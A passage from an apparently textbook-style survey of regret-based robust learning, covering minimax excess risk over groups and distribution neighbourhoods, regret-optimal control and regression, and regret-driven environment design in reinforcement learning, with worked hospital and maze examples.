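where X and Y are the features and outcome of a random patient. Training looks for the model whose highest score over all groups and all allowed functions u is lowest. Hastings and colleagues call this score an adversarial moment violation. Because the noise in Y averages zero for any given features, we can replace Y with μ_g and complete the square:

score = E_g[(μ_g − f)²] − E_g[(μ_g − f − u)²].

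The score is highest when u equals μ_g − f, where it equals the average squared distance between the model and the true expected outcome. In the guessing problem, if the model predicts 0.3, group 2's score for a constant u is 0.4u − u². Its maximum, at u = 0.2, is 0.04, which is the group's excess risk and does not include the coin's variance of 0.25.

The method assumes the adversary can use the difference between any two candidate models, and scaled-down versions of these differences. The adversary can then choose u = f_g − f, which makes the score equal to the excess risk. The highest score is therefore at least the excess risk and at most the squared distance to μ_g. For linear models with linear adversaries, it equals the excess risk. Hastings and colleagues also assume every group has some candidate close to μ_g. The trained model then has the same guarantee on its worst squared distance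 as the minimax excess model.

The adversary still has to learn something much like a reference, since f + u estimates the best model for the group, and it can overfit the training set in the same way. An adversary flexible enough to match every individual error would set u = y − f(x), and its score would be the raw loss, (y − f(x))². Training would then be the same as group DRO, as it is when a network memorizes the data and all the reference losses fall to zero. The developer therefore has to limit the adversary's flexibility, especially for small groups.

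Hastings and colleagues also consider multiplying the u² term by a constant. Values below 1 shift the objective from squared distance toward *multiaccuracy*, a fairness criterion that requires the model's average error to be small on every subpopulation the adversary can pick out.

In principle, the method still needs one adversary per group, so it doesn't obviously take less computation than fitting a reference model for each. For neural networks, however, Hastings and colleagues found a simplification that removes much of the adversarial training. They report that it runs faster than minimax regret optimization and performs comparably on artificial data and on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. They say the speedup is greatest when there are many groups, which partly answers Agarwal and Zhang's question of how to train on excess risk when the list of groups is long.

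## Regret over a neighbourhood of distributions

A developer with a list of groups can estimate a reference for each one, but often there is no list. For example, a hospital has one set of records, and next year's patients may differ from those in the records in ways nobody has identified. One response is to take the worst case over every distribution close to the training data. The ambiguity set is then a neighbourhood containing infinitely many distributions, each with its own best achievable loss.

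### Reweighting the data or moving it

One kind of neighbourhood consists of the distributions we get by changing how much each recorded patient counts. In an invented example, 20% of a hospital's surgical patients have a complication, and the developer has no features, so must give everyone the same predicted probability c. Any fifth of these patients might be missing from the new population. If the missing fifth are all the patients with complications, the complication rate falls to 0%. If none of them had complications, it rises to 20/80, or 25%.

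In formulas, each example z gets a weight w(z), and the neighbourhood contains every reweighting with

0 ≤ w(z) ≤ B and E[w(z)] = 1,

where the expectation is over the training distribution. Dropping a fifth of the patients gives each of the others a weight of 1.25, so B = 1.25 here. With B = 1, the neighbourhood contains only the training distribution.

Reweighting can't produce a patient unlike those on record. The Wasserstein distance allows for new patients by moving the data. We pair the records of one distribution with those of the other, measure how far apart each pair is, and choose the pairing that makes these distances smallest overall. For distributions P and Q,

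W₂(P, Q) = min over pairings of √E‖Z − Z′‖²,

where Z and Z′ are the paired records. The neighbourhood contains every Q with W₂(P, Q) ≤ ε. If a faulty device adds 0.1 to every reading, the distribution moves by 0.1. Moving 1% of the records by a full unit costs no more than that.

### A second optimization inside the worst case

Because the reference changes with every distribution, the worst case for excess risk contains a second search:

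max_Q max_f′ [R_Q(f) − R_Q(f′)].

Here f′ is a rival model, which may be the best candidate for Q. For bounded weights, Agarwal and Zhang adapt a known result for raw risk to replace the search over distributions with a search for a single number η:

max_f′ min_η { η + B · E[(ℓ(f) − ℓ(f′) − η)₊] }.

The difference ℓ(f) − ℓ(f′) is how much more the model loses than the rival on one example. The subscript plus replaces negative values with zero, so only differences above the threshold η count. For a fixed rival, the best η is the cutoff for the fraction 1/B of examples on which the model does worst relative to the rival. Multiplying by B turns an average over all the data into an average over that fraction, and adding η restores the amount subtracted from each difference. The result is the model's average extra loss relative to the rival on those examples, which are the worst 80% in the hospital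 example.

Under squared error, if the prediction is 0.2 and a rival predicts 0, the difference in loss is 0.04 for a patient without a complication and 0.64 − 1 = −0.36 for a patient with one. The worst 80% are all the patients without complications, so η = 0.04 and the formula gives 0.04. If the rival predicts 0.25 instead, the differences are −0.0225 and 0.0775, η = −0.0225, and the formula gives −0.0225 + 1.25 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.0025.

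The worst excess risk is therefore 0.04. But a search that starts from the rival 0.25 and accepts only improvements will never find it, because every path to the rival 0 passes through 0.2, where the rival is the model itself and the difference is zero. Raw risk avoids this problem because it doesn't involve f′, so the developer can minimize over the model and η together, which is a single convex problem for many losses.

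The formula also requires that the weights be allowed to depend on the outcome. A developer may instead believe that the mix of patients will change but that patients with the same features will have the same chance of a complication as before (*covariate shift*). Agarwal and Zhang note that the formula doesn't apply to the smaller neighbourhood that contains only such shifts.

The hospital example has the same losses as Savage's coin example, so we can find the answers directly. The excess risk of a prediction c is (c − p)², where the complication rate p is between 0 and 0.25, so minimax excess risk predicts the midpoint, 0.125. The raw risk adds p(1 − p), and for any c below 0.5 the total is largest at p = 0.25, so worst-case training on raw risk predicts 0.25. Ordinary training predicts 0.2.

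### Least squares in a Wasserstein neighbourhood

In *Regret-Optimal Wasserstein-Robust Linear Regression*, Nietert and Kuhn (2026) study linear regression with squared error when the learner sees one distribution and must predict well on another within distance ε of it. They work out how much excess risk the learner cannot avoid.

In a model with one feature x, the outcome is y = ax + e, where x has variance v, the noise e has variance σ², and both have mean zero. Moving the distribution a small distance ε can make a the wrong slope in three ways.

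| Shift | Change in the best slope | Excess risk of the old slope |
|---|---|---|
| Move each outcome in proportion to x | ε/√v | ε² |
| Shrink the feature | aε/√v | a²ε² |
| Move the feature in proportion to the noise e | σε/v | σ²ε²/v |

The most harmful shift combines all three, and its excess risk is the sum of the last column. The smallest worst-case excess risk is therefore about κε², where

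κ = 1 + a² + σ²/v.

Nietert and Kuhn call κ the condition number. With several features and outcomes, κ is 1 plus the largest eigenvalue of AAᵀ + Σ_E/λ. Here A is the matrix of coefficients, Σ_E is the covariance of the noise, and λ is the smallest variance of the features in any direction.

κ still includes outcome noise, because noise makes it easier for a small shift to create a false relationship between the feature and the outcome. With a = v = 1 and ε = 0.1, the unavoidable excess risk is about 0.03 if the noise variance is 1 and about 0.11 if it is 9.

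The choice of method hardly matters when the shift size ε is at most a quarter of the features' standard deviation in their least variable direction. For problems with condition number at most κ, ordinary least squares, worst-case training on raw risk (Wasserstein DRO) and minimax excess risk then all have worst excess risk within a constant factor of κε². The methods differ more for larger shifts. The table shows how the worst excess risk grows with the number of features p and outcomes m, omitting constant factors and assuming κ is at least 2.

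| Method | Worst excess risk |
|---|---|
| Ordinary least squares | Unbounded |
| Wasserstein DRO | (√min(p, m) · κ + √(mκ)) ε² |
| Minimax excess risk | κε² |
| Spectral-norm regularization | κε² |

Ordinary least squares fails when a shift nearly removes a feature. Suppose the true outcome is always zero and the feature varies little. If a small distortion changes the recorded feature to 0.001t and the recorded outcome to 0.1t, where t varies across records, the fitted slope is 100.

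Wasserstein DRO attains the best rate when there is one outcome or a small, fixed number of outcomes. More generally, its rate depends on the *effective rank* of the noise, which is the total noise variance divided by the variance in the noisiest direction. For example, if a hundred outcomes share one source of noise, the effective rank is 1 and DRO does well. If their noise is instead independent and of the same size, the effective rank is 100 and DRO's rate can be about 10 times worse than the best rate.

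Nietert and Kuhn's main experiment shows how this happens. Its largest version has 200 features and 200 outcomes. Each outcome equals its matching feature, and all but the first have added noise of variance 1. In the training data, the first feature is shrunk to 27% of its true size. Ordinary least squares compensates with a coefficient of 3.76 instead of 1, which gives an excess risk of 7.6 on the undistorted data. By their formula for the worst-case risk, DRO uses the same coefficient. Almost all of the worst-case risk comes from the other 199 outcomes, and a coefficient of 3.76 fits the first outcome perfectly in the training data, so reducing it would not lower the worst-case risk. DRO also shrinks the other coefficients slightly, which brings its excess risk to about 8.

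Spectral-norm regularization, their simpler alternative, minimizes

R_P(A) + ε²‖A‖²,

where ‖A‖ is the most that the coefficient matrix can stretch any vector. This penalizes the largest effect directly. In the experiment it reduces the inflated coefficient to about 0.996, and the excess risk, ignoring sampling error, is only 0.003. With a single outcome, the penalty is the sum of the squared coefficients, so the method is the same as ridge regression, which standard statistical software provides.

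They also found an exact way to compute minimax excess risk here. The worst excess risk of A is the minimum, over numbers η greater than 1 + ‖A‖², of

η { ε² − ‖S_X‖² + top_p[S_XᵀS_X + E_Aᵀ((η − 1)I − AAᵀ)⁻¹E_A] }.

The matrices S_X and E_A represent the features and the model's residuals, ‖S_X‖² is the sum of the squared entries of S_X, and top_p adds up the p largest eigenvalues. The number η sets the penalty for moving the data. A rival's predictions are combinations of p features, so choosing a rival amounts to choosing a p-dimensional space, and the best choice gives the p largest eigenvalues. The expression is convex in A and η together, so a downhill search won't get stuck as it could in the hospital example. Nietert and Kuhn leave the speed of such a search to future work, since spectral-norm regularization has the same rate and is easier to compute.

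In the experiments, excess risk grew with the number of outcomes for DRO but not for minimax excess risk or spectral-norm regularization. This result depended on knowing the radius ε. Spectral-norm regularization did best when the assumed radius was below the true one, and minimax excess risk did best for most larger values. When the assumed radius was far too large, ordinary least squares beat all three methods.

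A test on real data gave a similar but less pronounced result. Nietert and Kuhn artificially halved one of the packet counts in the training data, then predicted hourly traffic in bytes from packet counts for up to 268 institutions on a Czech research network. They caution that the differences between methods may not hold everywhere.

According to Nietert and Kuhn, a 2025 paper by Fiechtner and Blanchet on Wasserstein regret shows that ordinary training minimizes the worst-case regret at every radius when the loss is jointly quadratic in the decision and the uncertain quantity. This result covers predicting a constant under squared error but not regression, because regression multiplies the coefficients by features that may also shift.

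### Knowing the distribution or knowing the outcome

The references so far come from an oracle who knows the distribution but not each patient's outcome. Regret against this oracle is *ex ante*. It is *ex post* if the oracle also knows the outcomes.

The difference between ex post and ex ante regret is large for prediction. An oracle who knows which patients will have complications makes no errors, so its loss is zero. Subtracting it leaves in all the noise that the subtraction was meant to remove, and ex post regret equals raw loss. In the hospital example, minimizing the worst expected ex post regret therefore gives a prediction of 0.25, the same as DRO, whereas minimizing the worst ex ante regret gives 0.125.

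In control engineering, some loss can be unavoidable even when the disturbance is known in advance. Suppose that a controller chooses a push u, a disturbance w follows, and the loss is (u + w)² + u², which penalizes both the final distance from zero and the effort. Let w be 0 or 2 with equal probability. Given only these probabilities, the best push is u = −0.5, with an average loss of 1.5. If w were known in advance, the best push would be −w/2, with an average loss of 1. The push of −0.5 therefore has an ex ante regret of 0 and an ex post regret of 0.5.

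For any push, the expected ex post regret here is

2(u + μ/2)² + Var(w)/2,

where μ is the mean disturbance. The first term is the ex ante regret. The second is the value of foresight, which no real controller can obtain, and it is larger for noisier disturbances.

Ex post regret is easier to compute, though. The clairvoyant's loss depends on the outcome, not the distribution, so we can calculate it once for each outcome and subtract it from the learner's loss. We can then find the worst-case distribution without also searching for the best competing decision.

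Al Taha and Bitar (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Regret Optimal Control Under Moment-Based Ambiguity Sets*, use ex post regret for systems that run over many steps. They assume that the mean and covariance of the disturbances lie within given distances of estimated values. Their optimal controller has two parts. It starts from the actions that a clairvoyant controller would take on average if the estimated mean were correct, then corrects them as the actual disturbances arrive. The correction rule K minimizes

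Tr(Σ̂C) + r₁‖C‖_∞ + r₂‖C‖_q,

where C measures how far K's actions are from the clairvoyant's. The first term is the expected regret under the estimated covariance Σ̂. The other two are penalties for uncertainty about the mean (r₁) and the covariance (r₂), and they use different measures of the size of C. With r₁ = r₂ = 0, the result is ordinary stochastic control. As r₁ grows, the controller approaches earlier designs that minimize regret against the worst single sequence of disturbances.

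The problem is convex. Al Taha and Bitar report that their controllers can do better on new data than earlier regret controllers based on Wasserstein neighbourhoods. They say minimizing regret can give "more balanced performance across the ambiguity set", possibly with a higher worst-case loss.

### Giving up bad cases for good ones

In *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization*, Kurtz and van Parys (2026) object to this trade. In their example, a firm places a delivery hub to minimize the average squared distance to its customers, whose distribution it can only predict. The regret-optimal location is the centre of all the average customer positions that the neighbourhood allows. If customers could appear anywhere, this centre is the predicted average, so minimizing regret adds no protection. If customers can live only in certain places, the centre can lie elsewhere. In their example, the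 regret-optimal hub had a higher worst-case loss than the ordinary location at every radius, including zero, where the prediction is exactly right.

The complication example behaves in the same way. The table gives the risk of four predictions at three complication rates.

| Prediction | Rule | Risk at 0% | Risk at 20% (predicted) | Risk at 25% (worst) | Largest excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
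| 0.125 | Minimax excess risk | 0.0156 | 0.1656 | 0.2031 | 0.0156 |
| 0.2 | Ordinary training | 0.0400 | 0.1600 | 0.1900 | 0.0400 |
| 0.225 | Kurtz and van Parys | 0.0506 | 0.1606 | 0.1881 | 0.0506 |
| 0.25 | DRO | 0.0625 | 0.1625 | 0.1875 | 0.0625 |

Minimax excess risk does worse than ordinary training in both the predicted case and the worst case. It does better only when complications are rare, so it would be of little use to a hospital that wanted protection from a bad year.

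Kurtz and van Parys propose a different subtraction. For each radius γ, the *adversarial regret* of a decision x is

A(x, γ) = (worst cost of x within radius γ) − (lowest worst cost that any decision achieves within radius γ).

The reference is now the cost of a robust decision made by someone who knew the radius γ, which measures how wrong the prediction could be. The adversarial regret A(x, γ) is the gap between the worst-case cost of decision x at that radius and this reference. GARO chooses the decision with the smallest α such that A(x, γ) ≤ αφ(γ) at every radius, where the user's function φ sets how much regret is acceptable as the prediction gets worse. With φ = 1, GARO minimizes the largest adversarial regret over all radii. No other decision can then have a smaller adversarial regret at every radius, a property that the regret-optimal hub lacks.

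In the complication example, let B range from 1 to 1.25. The worst complication rate is then 0.2B, the best robust prediction equals that rate, and the adversarial regret of c is (c − 0.2B)². The maximum regret over B is smallest at c = 0.225, halfway between the predictions from ordinary training (0.2) and DRO (0.25). Only the two end points of the range affect this maximum, and Kurtz and van Parys show that the same is true whenever the worst-case cost is a straight-line function of the radius and φ is concave. Minimising adversarial regret is then much easier than minimising ordinary regret, which is NP-hard even for linear problems.

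The minimax excess risk rule evens out excess risk, the gap to the best possible result, but this can make the raw risk less even. In the table, the rule's excess risk is 0.0156 at both extremes, while DRO's is 0.0625 at one and 0 at the other. However, the rule's raw risk ranges from 0.0156 to 0.2031, the widest range of any row.

Kurtz and van Parys's experiments support this. They simulated a buyer who must choose among 50 goods before knowing their prices, using 25 combinations of problems and datasets. With normally distributed prices, the regret method was the only one that did well in the cheapest cases, but its costs also varied the most. It returned the ordinary solution for small neighbourhoods and did very badly for larger ones, on average and in the worst case. With heavy-tailed prices, its worst-case cost was about as low as any other method's, but its average cost was the highest.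 GARO generally had the best balance between average and worst-case cost, although its worst-case cost under heavy tails was sensitive to the choice of φ.

These results are weaker evidence against the ex ante regret used for prediction. The exact regret problem was too hard to solve, so the regret method used only price lists from the training data. It also compared the buyer with someone who knew the actual prices, an ex post benchmark.

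The objection is strongest when the distributions are possible futures for one decision maker, who may reasonably prefer protection in a bad year to a better result in a good one. With hospitals A and B, though, the good case is a real hospital, A, where the age model would misdiagnose an extra 14% of patients. GARO would not help those patients, because at any one radius it subtracts the same number from the loss on every distribution. If every neighbourhood contained both hospitals, the age model would have an adversarial regret of zero and the blood model 2 points, so GARO would choose the age model, as group DRO did.

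## Regret in reinforcement learning environments

So far, the worst case has been taken over distributions of recorded data. In reinforcement learning, the developer often has a simulator that can generate new situations, so an adversary can search for the worst one during training.

A reinforcement learning agent acts step by step and collects rewards. Its rule for choosing actions is its *policy* π, and its expected total reward is its *return*, U. A *level* θ is one configuration of the environment, such as a particular maze. Levels take the place of groups here, policies take the place of models, and risk is the negative of return. The excess risk of a policy on a level is therefore

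Regret(π, θ) = max_π′ U(π′, θ) − U(π, θ).

*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) named this kind of training *unsupervised environment design*. The developer specifies what can vary, such as the positions of walls, and an algorithm chooses the levels. Choosing them at random is called domain randomization and corresponds to ordinary training on average loss. An adversary that looks for the level with the lowest return corresponds to group DRO, and one that looks for the level with the highest regret corresponds to minimax excess risk.

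### Unsolvable mazes

In Dennis and colleagues' main experiment, the adversary places an agent, a goal and up to 50 wall blocks on a 13-by-13 grid. The agent receives a reward of 1 − 0.9M/T if it reaches the goal after M of the T allowed steps, and nothing if it fails to reach it.

An adversary that builds mazes to minimize the agent's return can wall off the goal. Every policy then scores zero, so the agent has nothing to learn and no other maze would lower its return further. The sealed maze has the same effect as a noisy group, whose high loss no model can reduce. But the best possible return in the sealed maze is also zero, so the regret is zero. An adversary that maximizes regret therefore has to build a maze that some policy can solve.

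Averaging over levels has a different problem, since it can select a policy that fails completely on one level. In an example from Dennis and colleagues, one policy returns 75 on each of five levels, and five others each return 100 on four levels and 0 on the other. Averaging selects one of those five, because their mean return is 80 rather than 75. Minimax regret selects the steady policy, whose largest regret is 25.

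They also prove that minimax regret selects a policy that succeeds on every solvable level, if such a policy exists. The result assumes that the returns for success differ from one another by less than C, the gap between the lowest return that counts as success and the highest that counts as failure, and that the returns for failure do too. A policy that fails on a solvable level then has a regret of at least C there, while a policy that succeeds on every solvable level has a regret below C on all levels.

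### PAIRED

Regret depends on the best return for each level, which the developer rarely knows. Dennis and colleagues' method, PAIRED, estimates it with a second agent. The agent they want to train is the *protagonist*, the second agent is the *antagonist*, and a third network, the generator, builds the levels. Each round has four steps:

1. The generator builds a level.
2. Both agents play it several times.
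3. The algorithm estimates regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return.
4. It updates the generator and the antagonist to raise this difference, and the protagonist to lower it.

The reward for speed helps keep the mazes at a suitable difficulty. Suppose agents have 250 steps and the protagonist fails. The estimated regret is 0.964 if the antagonist needs 10 steps and 0.64 if it needs 100. The generator therefore gains most from the easiest maze that the protagonist cannot yet solve, and has to build harder ones as the protagonist improves.

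Dennis and colleagues tested the agents on human-designed mazes they had never seen. On the two hardest, PAIRED agents reached the goal in 40% and 18% of trials. Agents trained against a return-minimizing adversary reached it in 10% and 0%, and agents trained with domain randomization never reached it. These results are now mainly of historical interest, because methods that store and replay good levels have generally done better than trained generators.

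### A weak antagonist

PAIRED measures the protagonist's regret against the antagonist's return. Dennis and colleagues prove that the protagonist has the smallest possible worst-case regret if it responds as well as possible to the antagonist and generator, and those two together respond as well as possible to it. If each player is only responding well on its own, they prove only that the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist on every level, a guarantee that is almost worthless when the antagonist is poor.

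A weak antagonist sets the reference return too low, so PAIRED underestimates regret. The error is likely to be largest on the hardest levels, whereas an equal error on every level would do no harm, as with other estimated references. If neither agent has learned to open a locked door, a maze behind such a door has an estimated regret of zero, just like a sealed maze, and the generator gets no reward for building it. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also criticizes PAIRED because it approximates regret badly when the antagonist lacks a learning signal.

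Dennis and colleagues had a similar problem with a generator that filled in the grid square by square. The agents learned to solve mazes with paths of only about 2 steps, compared with about 15 with the usual generator. They suspect that the untrained generator mostly built impossible mazes, so neither agent could learn and the estimated regret gave the generator no guidance.

Another version of the method used the best agent in a group as the antagonist, to strengthen the reference. It still beat domain randomization and the return-minimizing adversary on the hard mazes, but it did worse than the original method, probably because the generator could no longer coordinate with one fixed antagonist, as the stronger of the two proofs requires.

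### Do the usual estimates measure regret?

Training an antagonist is also inefficient, and *PACE* (2026) cites this as the motivation for prioritized level replay (PLR). PLR generates random levels, scores each by its estimated regret and keeps the highest-scoring ones for training. A later version, ACCEL, also makes small random edits to the levels it keeps.

Both usually use one of two scores, which they calculate from the agent's own attempts and its *value function*, a learned prediction of the return it will get from its current position. Maximum Monte Carlo (MaxMC) subtracts the predicted return from the highest return the agent has achieved on the level, and averages the difference over the attempt. Positive value loss (PVL) averages how far results exceed the predictions, and counts any shortfall as zero.

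MaxMC can misestimate regret. If the agent has never solved a solvable level, its best return is zero, so the level looks unsolvable. If the agent always solves a level worth 1 but predicts a return of only 0.7, the MaxMC estimate is 0.3 even though the true regret is zero.

Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, tested both scores, MaxMC and PVL, on a simulated robot that finds its way to a goal using laser distance readings. They collected 2,500 levels on which a trained agent's success rates were spread evenly from 0 to 100%. MaxMC rose slightly with the agent's success rate, and PVL gave high scores to many levels the agent had already mastered. On a solvable level with a reward of 1 for success, an agent with success rate p has a regret of 1 − p, so an accurate score would fall as the success rate rises. They suspect that the value function is at fault, because the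 robot sees too little of its surroundings to predict its return well.

Sampling for Learnability (SFL) scores each level by its *learnability*, p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate on that level. The score is highest when the agent succeeds half the time. SFL estimates p from repeated attempts on thousands of random levels and trains the agent on those with the highest scores.

They also trained an agent using the failure rate, 1 − p, as the score. When they allowed only solvable levels, this score was close to true regret, and the agent did about as well as SFL. When they also allowed unsolvable levels, the agent did poorly, because an unsolvable level has a failure rate of 100% and gets the highest possible score. Regret is this raw loss minus the lowest achievable failure rate, which is 0 for a solvable level and 1 for an unsolvable one, so knowing which levels are solvable is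 enough to know what to subtract. Since the score is otherwise the same, the comparison is good evidence that the subtraction matters.

On the robot task, SFL had about the same average success rate as PLR, ACCEL and domain randomization, but it did better when each method was judged on the levels where it performed worst, out of 10,000 solvable levels. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) later used the learnability score. The score suits only tasks that end in success or failure, and it is zero for any level the agent has never solved, including hard levels that the agent could eventually learn.

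### Estimating regret from falling predictions

In *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026), Mead, Lacerda and colleagues studied mazes where hard levels are rare. They added a key and a locked door to the usual maze. In most random mazes the agent can ignore both, but in a few the door blocks the only route to the goal.

Their score, maximised negative advantage (MNA), looks for moments when the agent's predicted return falls. Suppose that the agent starts with an expected return of 0.2, happens to pick up the key, which raises it to 0.9, and then wanders off and fails. If the maze has no randomness and the predictions are right, a better policy could copy the agent's moves as far as the key and expect at least 0.9 from there. The best return is therefore at least 0.9, and the regret at least 0.7. In general, ignoring discounting and rewards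 along the way,

Regret ≥ max_t V(s_t) − V(s_0),

where V(s_t) is the predicted return at step t. The published score averages several versions of this bound, to limit the effect of errors in V.

On mazes that required the key, PLR did extremely badly with MaxMC or PVL and much better with MNA. SFL also did poorly. The best results came from combining MNA with a new generator, DEGen, which builds each part of the maze only when the agent first sees it. The generator can therefore be rewarded for particular parts of a maze, not only for the finished maze. DEGen's advantage grew on larger mazes, where random sampling seldom produces a level that needs the key. However, training took about four times as long as with PLR.

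Like the older scores, MNA can give an unsolvable maze a high score when the value function is overoptimistic. Mead and colleagues therefore set the score to zero for any level the agent has never solved. As a result, a solvable level also scores zero until the agent has solved it at least once by chance.

### Regret that no policy can remove

Even with an exact reference, a level can have high regret that training cannot reduce. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with two kinds of environment. The first is a T-shaped maze, where the agent must turn left or right without being able to see which side the goal is on. It receives 1 for the correct side and −1 for the wrong one. The second is an ordinary maze, which the agent can learn to solve for a reward of 0.9.

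| Policy | Regret, T-maze with goal on left | Regret, T-maze with goal on right | Regret, ordinary maze | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always turns left, solves the maze | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Turns at random, fails the maze | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Turns at random, solves the maze | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Minimax regret ranks the last two policies equally, although the third is clearly better. Regret is highest in the T-mazes, so the adversary chooses each of them half the time and stops showing the agent ordinary mazes. The agent has nothing more to learn from the T-mazes, and it may never learn to solve the ordinary ones. Beukman and colleagues call this *regret stagnation*.

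Subtracting the best return doesn't help because that return comes from the best policy for each T-maze separately, which always turns toward the goal. No single policy can always do this in both mazes, since they look the same. If the developer knew that the goal was equally likely to be on either side, they could treat the two T-mazes as one level with a random goal. The best average return would then be 0 instead of 1, and turning at random would have no regret. But the developer may not know the probabilities, or which levels look alike.

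Beukman and colleagues' refinement, *Bayesian level-perfect minimax regret*, doesn't need the probabilities. It solves the problem in stages:

1. Find a minimax regret policy over all the levels. In the example, the adversary uses only the T-mazes, and the agent learns to turn at random.
2. Fix the agent's behaviour in every situation that can arise in those levels.
3. Remove those levels and minimize the worst regret on the rest, changing the agent's behaviour only in other situations. The ordinary maze now sets the worst case, and its regret falls from 0.9 to 0.
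4. Repeat until no levels remain.

The overall worst-case regret stays at its minimum, and no stage can raise the worst regret on the levels that remain. The final policy may still do worse on the later levels than a policy trained only on them could. For example, if an ordinary maze began with a corridor that looked exactly like a T-maze, the agent would have to turn at random there too.

The algorithm based on this idea, ReMiDi, did much better than PLR in experiments, even when PLR used exact regret. In one experiment, the agent had to pull the one correct lever out of 64. It won or lost 1 when the answer was visible and 10 when it was hidden. With the answer hidden, a random guess has an expected return of about −9.7, compared with 10 for a policy that pulls the right lever, so the regret is about 19.7. Regret can't exceed 2 when the answer is visible, so PLR trained almost entirely on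 hidden answers, and its agent did badly when it could see the answer. The ReMiDi agent always pulled the correct lever when the answer was visible, and did no worse than PLR when it was hidden.

Beukman and colleagues designed these tasks to produce regret that no policy can remove, and they note that stagnation has not been a major problem on many earlier benchmarks. Sometimes one policy can do well everywhere. Inaccurate regret estimates can also hide the problem, so stagnation may become more common as estimates improve. ReMiDi also requires knowing which situations can arise in which levels, which is easy to compute in a small game but often impractical elsewhere.

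### Hints as a reference for language models

*SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applies regret-based design to language models. One model writes training environments as computer programs, along with a hint for each, and learns to solve them. Its reward for designing an environment is its return with the hint minus its return without it, so the model with the hint takes the antagonist's place.

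The hint makes a strong reference easy to obtain. But if the hint reveals something the solver cannot discover, such as the correct lever in the game above, the gap stays large however much the solver trains. The gap then resembles the ex post regret described in the previous section.

A 30-billion-parameter model scored an average of 5.3 points higher across eight benchmarks than the strongest alternative trained on a fixed set of environments. This comparison mostly shows the value of generating new environments. Liu and colleagues also report that the hint-based score outperformed one based on the solver's recent improvement, which is more direct evidence for using regret.

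### Learning the wrong goal

Minimax regret can also focus training on rare levels that reveal a mistake. In *goal misgeneralization*, an agent acts competently in new situations but pursues the wrong goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) gives the example of a mouse rewarded for finding cheese. If the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner during training, the mouse may learn to go to the corner instead.

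Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1 and the cheese is not in the corner in 1% of training mazes. Always going to the corner then lowers the average return by at most 0.01, so training that gets within 0.01 of the best average can produce either a policy that goes to the corner or one that goes to the cheese. But the corner policy's regret can be as high as 1 in a maze where the cheese is elsewhere, however rare such mazes are.

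Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if a policy's worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum, its average return on any mixture of the levels is within ε of the best possible. They assume the agent can see the whole level. One policy can then be optimal on every level, so the minimum worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of this minimum therefore has regret of at most ε on every level, and its average regret over any mixture is also at most ε.

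If the agent sees only part of the level, the bound has to include the regret that no policy can remove. A pair of T-mazes among the levels could then make the bound too loose to rule out the corner policy. The proof also covers only levels that the adversary can produce, and it requires the reward to be correct in the rare levels.

Maximizing the worst-case return gives no such protection when some levels allow only a low return. For example, if the cheese is out of reach in some mazes, a policy that goes to the corner and one that goes to the cheese both have a worst-case return of zero.

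In three small grid worlds, Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the share of revealing levels, where the two goals require different behaviour, from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. They then tested the agents only on revealing levels. The last column gives the approximate share needed for domain randomization to produce the right behaviour.

| Environment | Most training levels | Revealing levels | Share needed by domain randomization |
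|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Cheese in the top-left corner | Cheese elsewhere | 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Cheese and dish together | Cheese and dish apart | 1% |
| Keys and chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | 10% |

In the third environment the reward is for opening chests, and the mistake is to collect more keys than the chests require.

They compared domain randomization with PLR and ACCEL, running the latter two with both estimated and exact regret. In the cheese-in-the-corner environment, every regret-based method learned the right goal when 1% of levels were revealing. ACCEL with exact regret learned the right goal in all three environments, even when only 1 in 100,000 levels was revealing.

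The other combinations failed when revealing levels became too rare. PLR can only replay levels that random sampling has produced, and in the main experiments ACCEL's edits could not turn an ordinary level into a revealing one. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues allowed such edits, ACCEL could learn the right goal even if the original training distribution contained no revealing levels.

In the keys and chests environment, ACCEL did worse than domain randomization when it had to estimate regret. The estimate used the highest return so far as the reference. An agent seldom gets a high return by chance when there are only three chests, so the reference was too low on the revealing levels, which made their regret look small. ACCEL's ability to edit levels seems to have worsened the problem, because it could optimize the faulty estimate further than PLR could. Using exact regret solved the problem,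 but it came from an algorithm that computes the best route through each maze, and few real tasks have an equivalent.

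## Checking the trained model

A trained model's measured excess risk is only as reliable as the estimated reference losses. The worst excess alone also doesn't show which group it belongs to or how much reducing it raised the loss in other groups. A fuller report gives each group's size, raw loss, reference loss with its uncertainty, and excess loss. It should include the same figures for a model trained on average loss and for a group DRO model, to show the effect of subtracting the reference losses.

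### A table for three hospitals

The invented numbers below cover hospitals A and B and a third, small hospital, C. Losses are error rates on held-out patients, and the excess is in brackets, in percentage points. The ranges are 95% intervals for the sampling error in each reference.

| Hospital | Held-out patients | Reference | Average-loss model | Group DRO model | Minimax excess model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
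| A | 5,000 | 6% ± 0.7 | 7% (1) | 17% (11) | 9% (3) |
| B | 2,000 | 30% ± 2 | 33% (3) | 31% (1) | 34% (4) |
| C | 100 | 12% ± 6 | 22% (10) | 19% (7) | 16% (4) |

Hospital B has the highest raw loss under every model, so group DRO concentrates on it. The group DRO model misdiagnoses 40 fewer patients at B than the average-loss model, but 500 more at A. The minimax excess model has the highest error rate at B, but its largest excess is 4 points, compared with 10 and 11 for the other two. Agarwal and Zhang point out that neither rule's model is better on every distribution.

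The minimax excess model has a lower worst excess than the average-loss model but, given the group sizes, misdiagnoses more patients overall. It misdiagnoses 6 fewer of C's patients, but 100 more of A's and 20 more of B's. Some developers would reject that trade-off.

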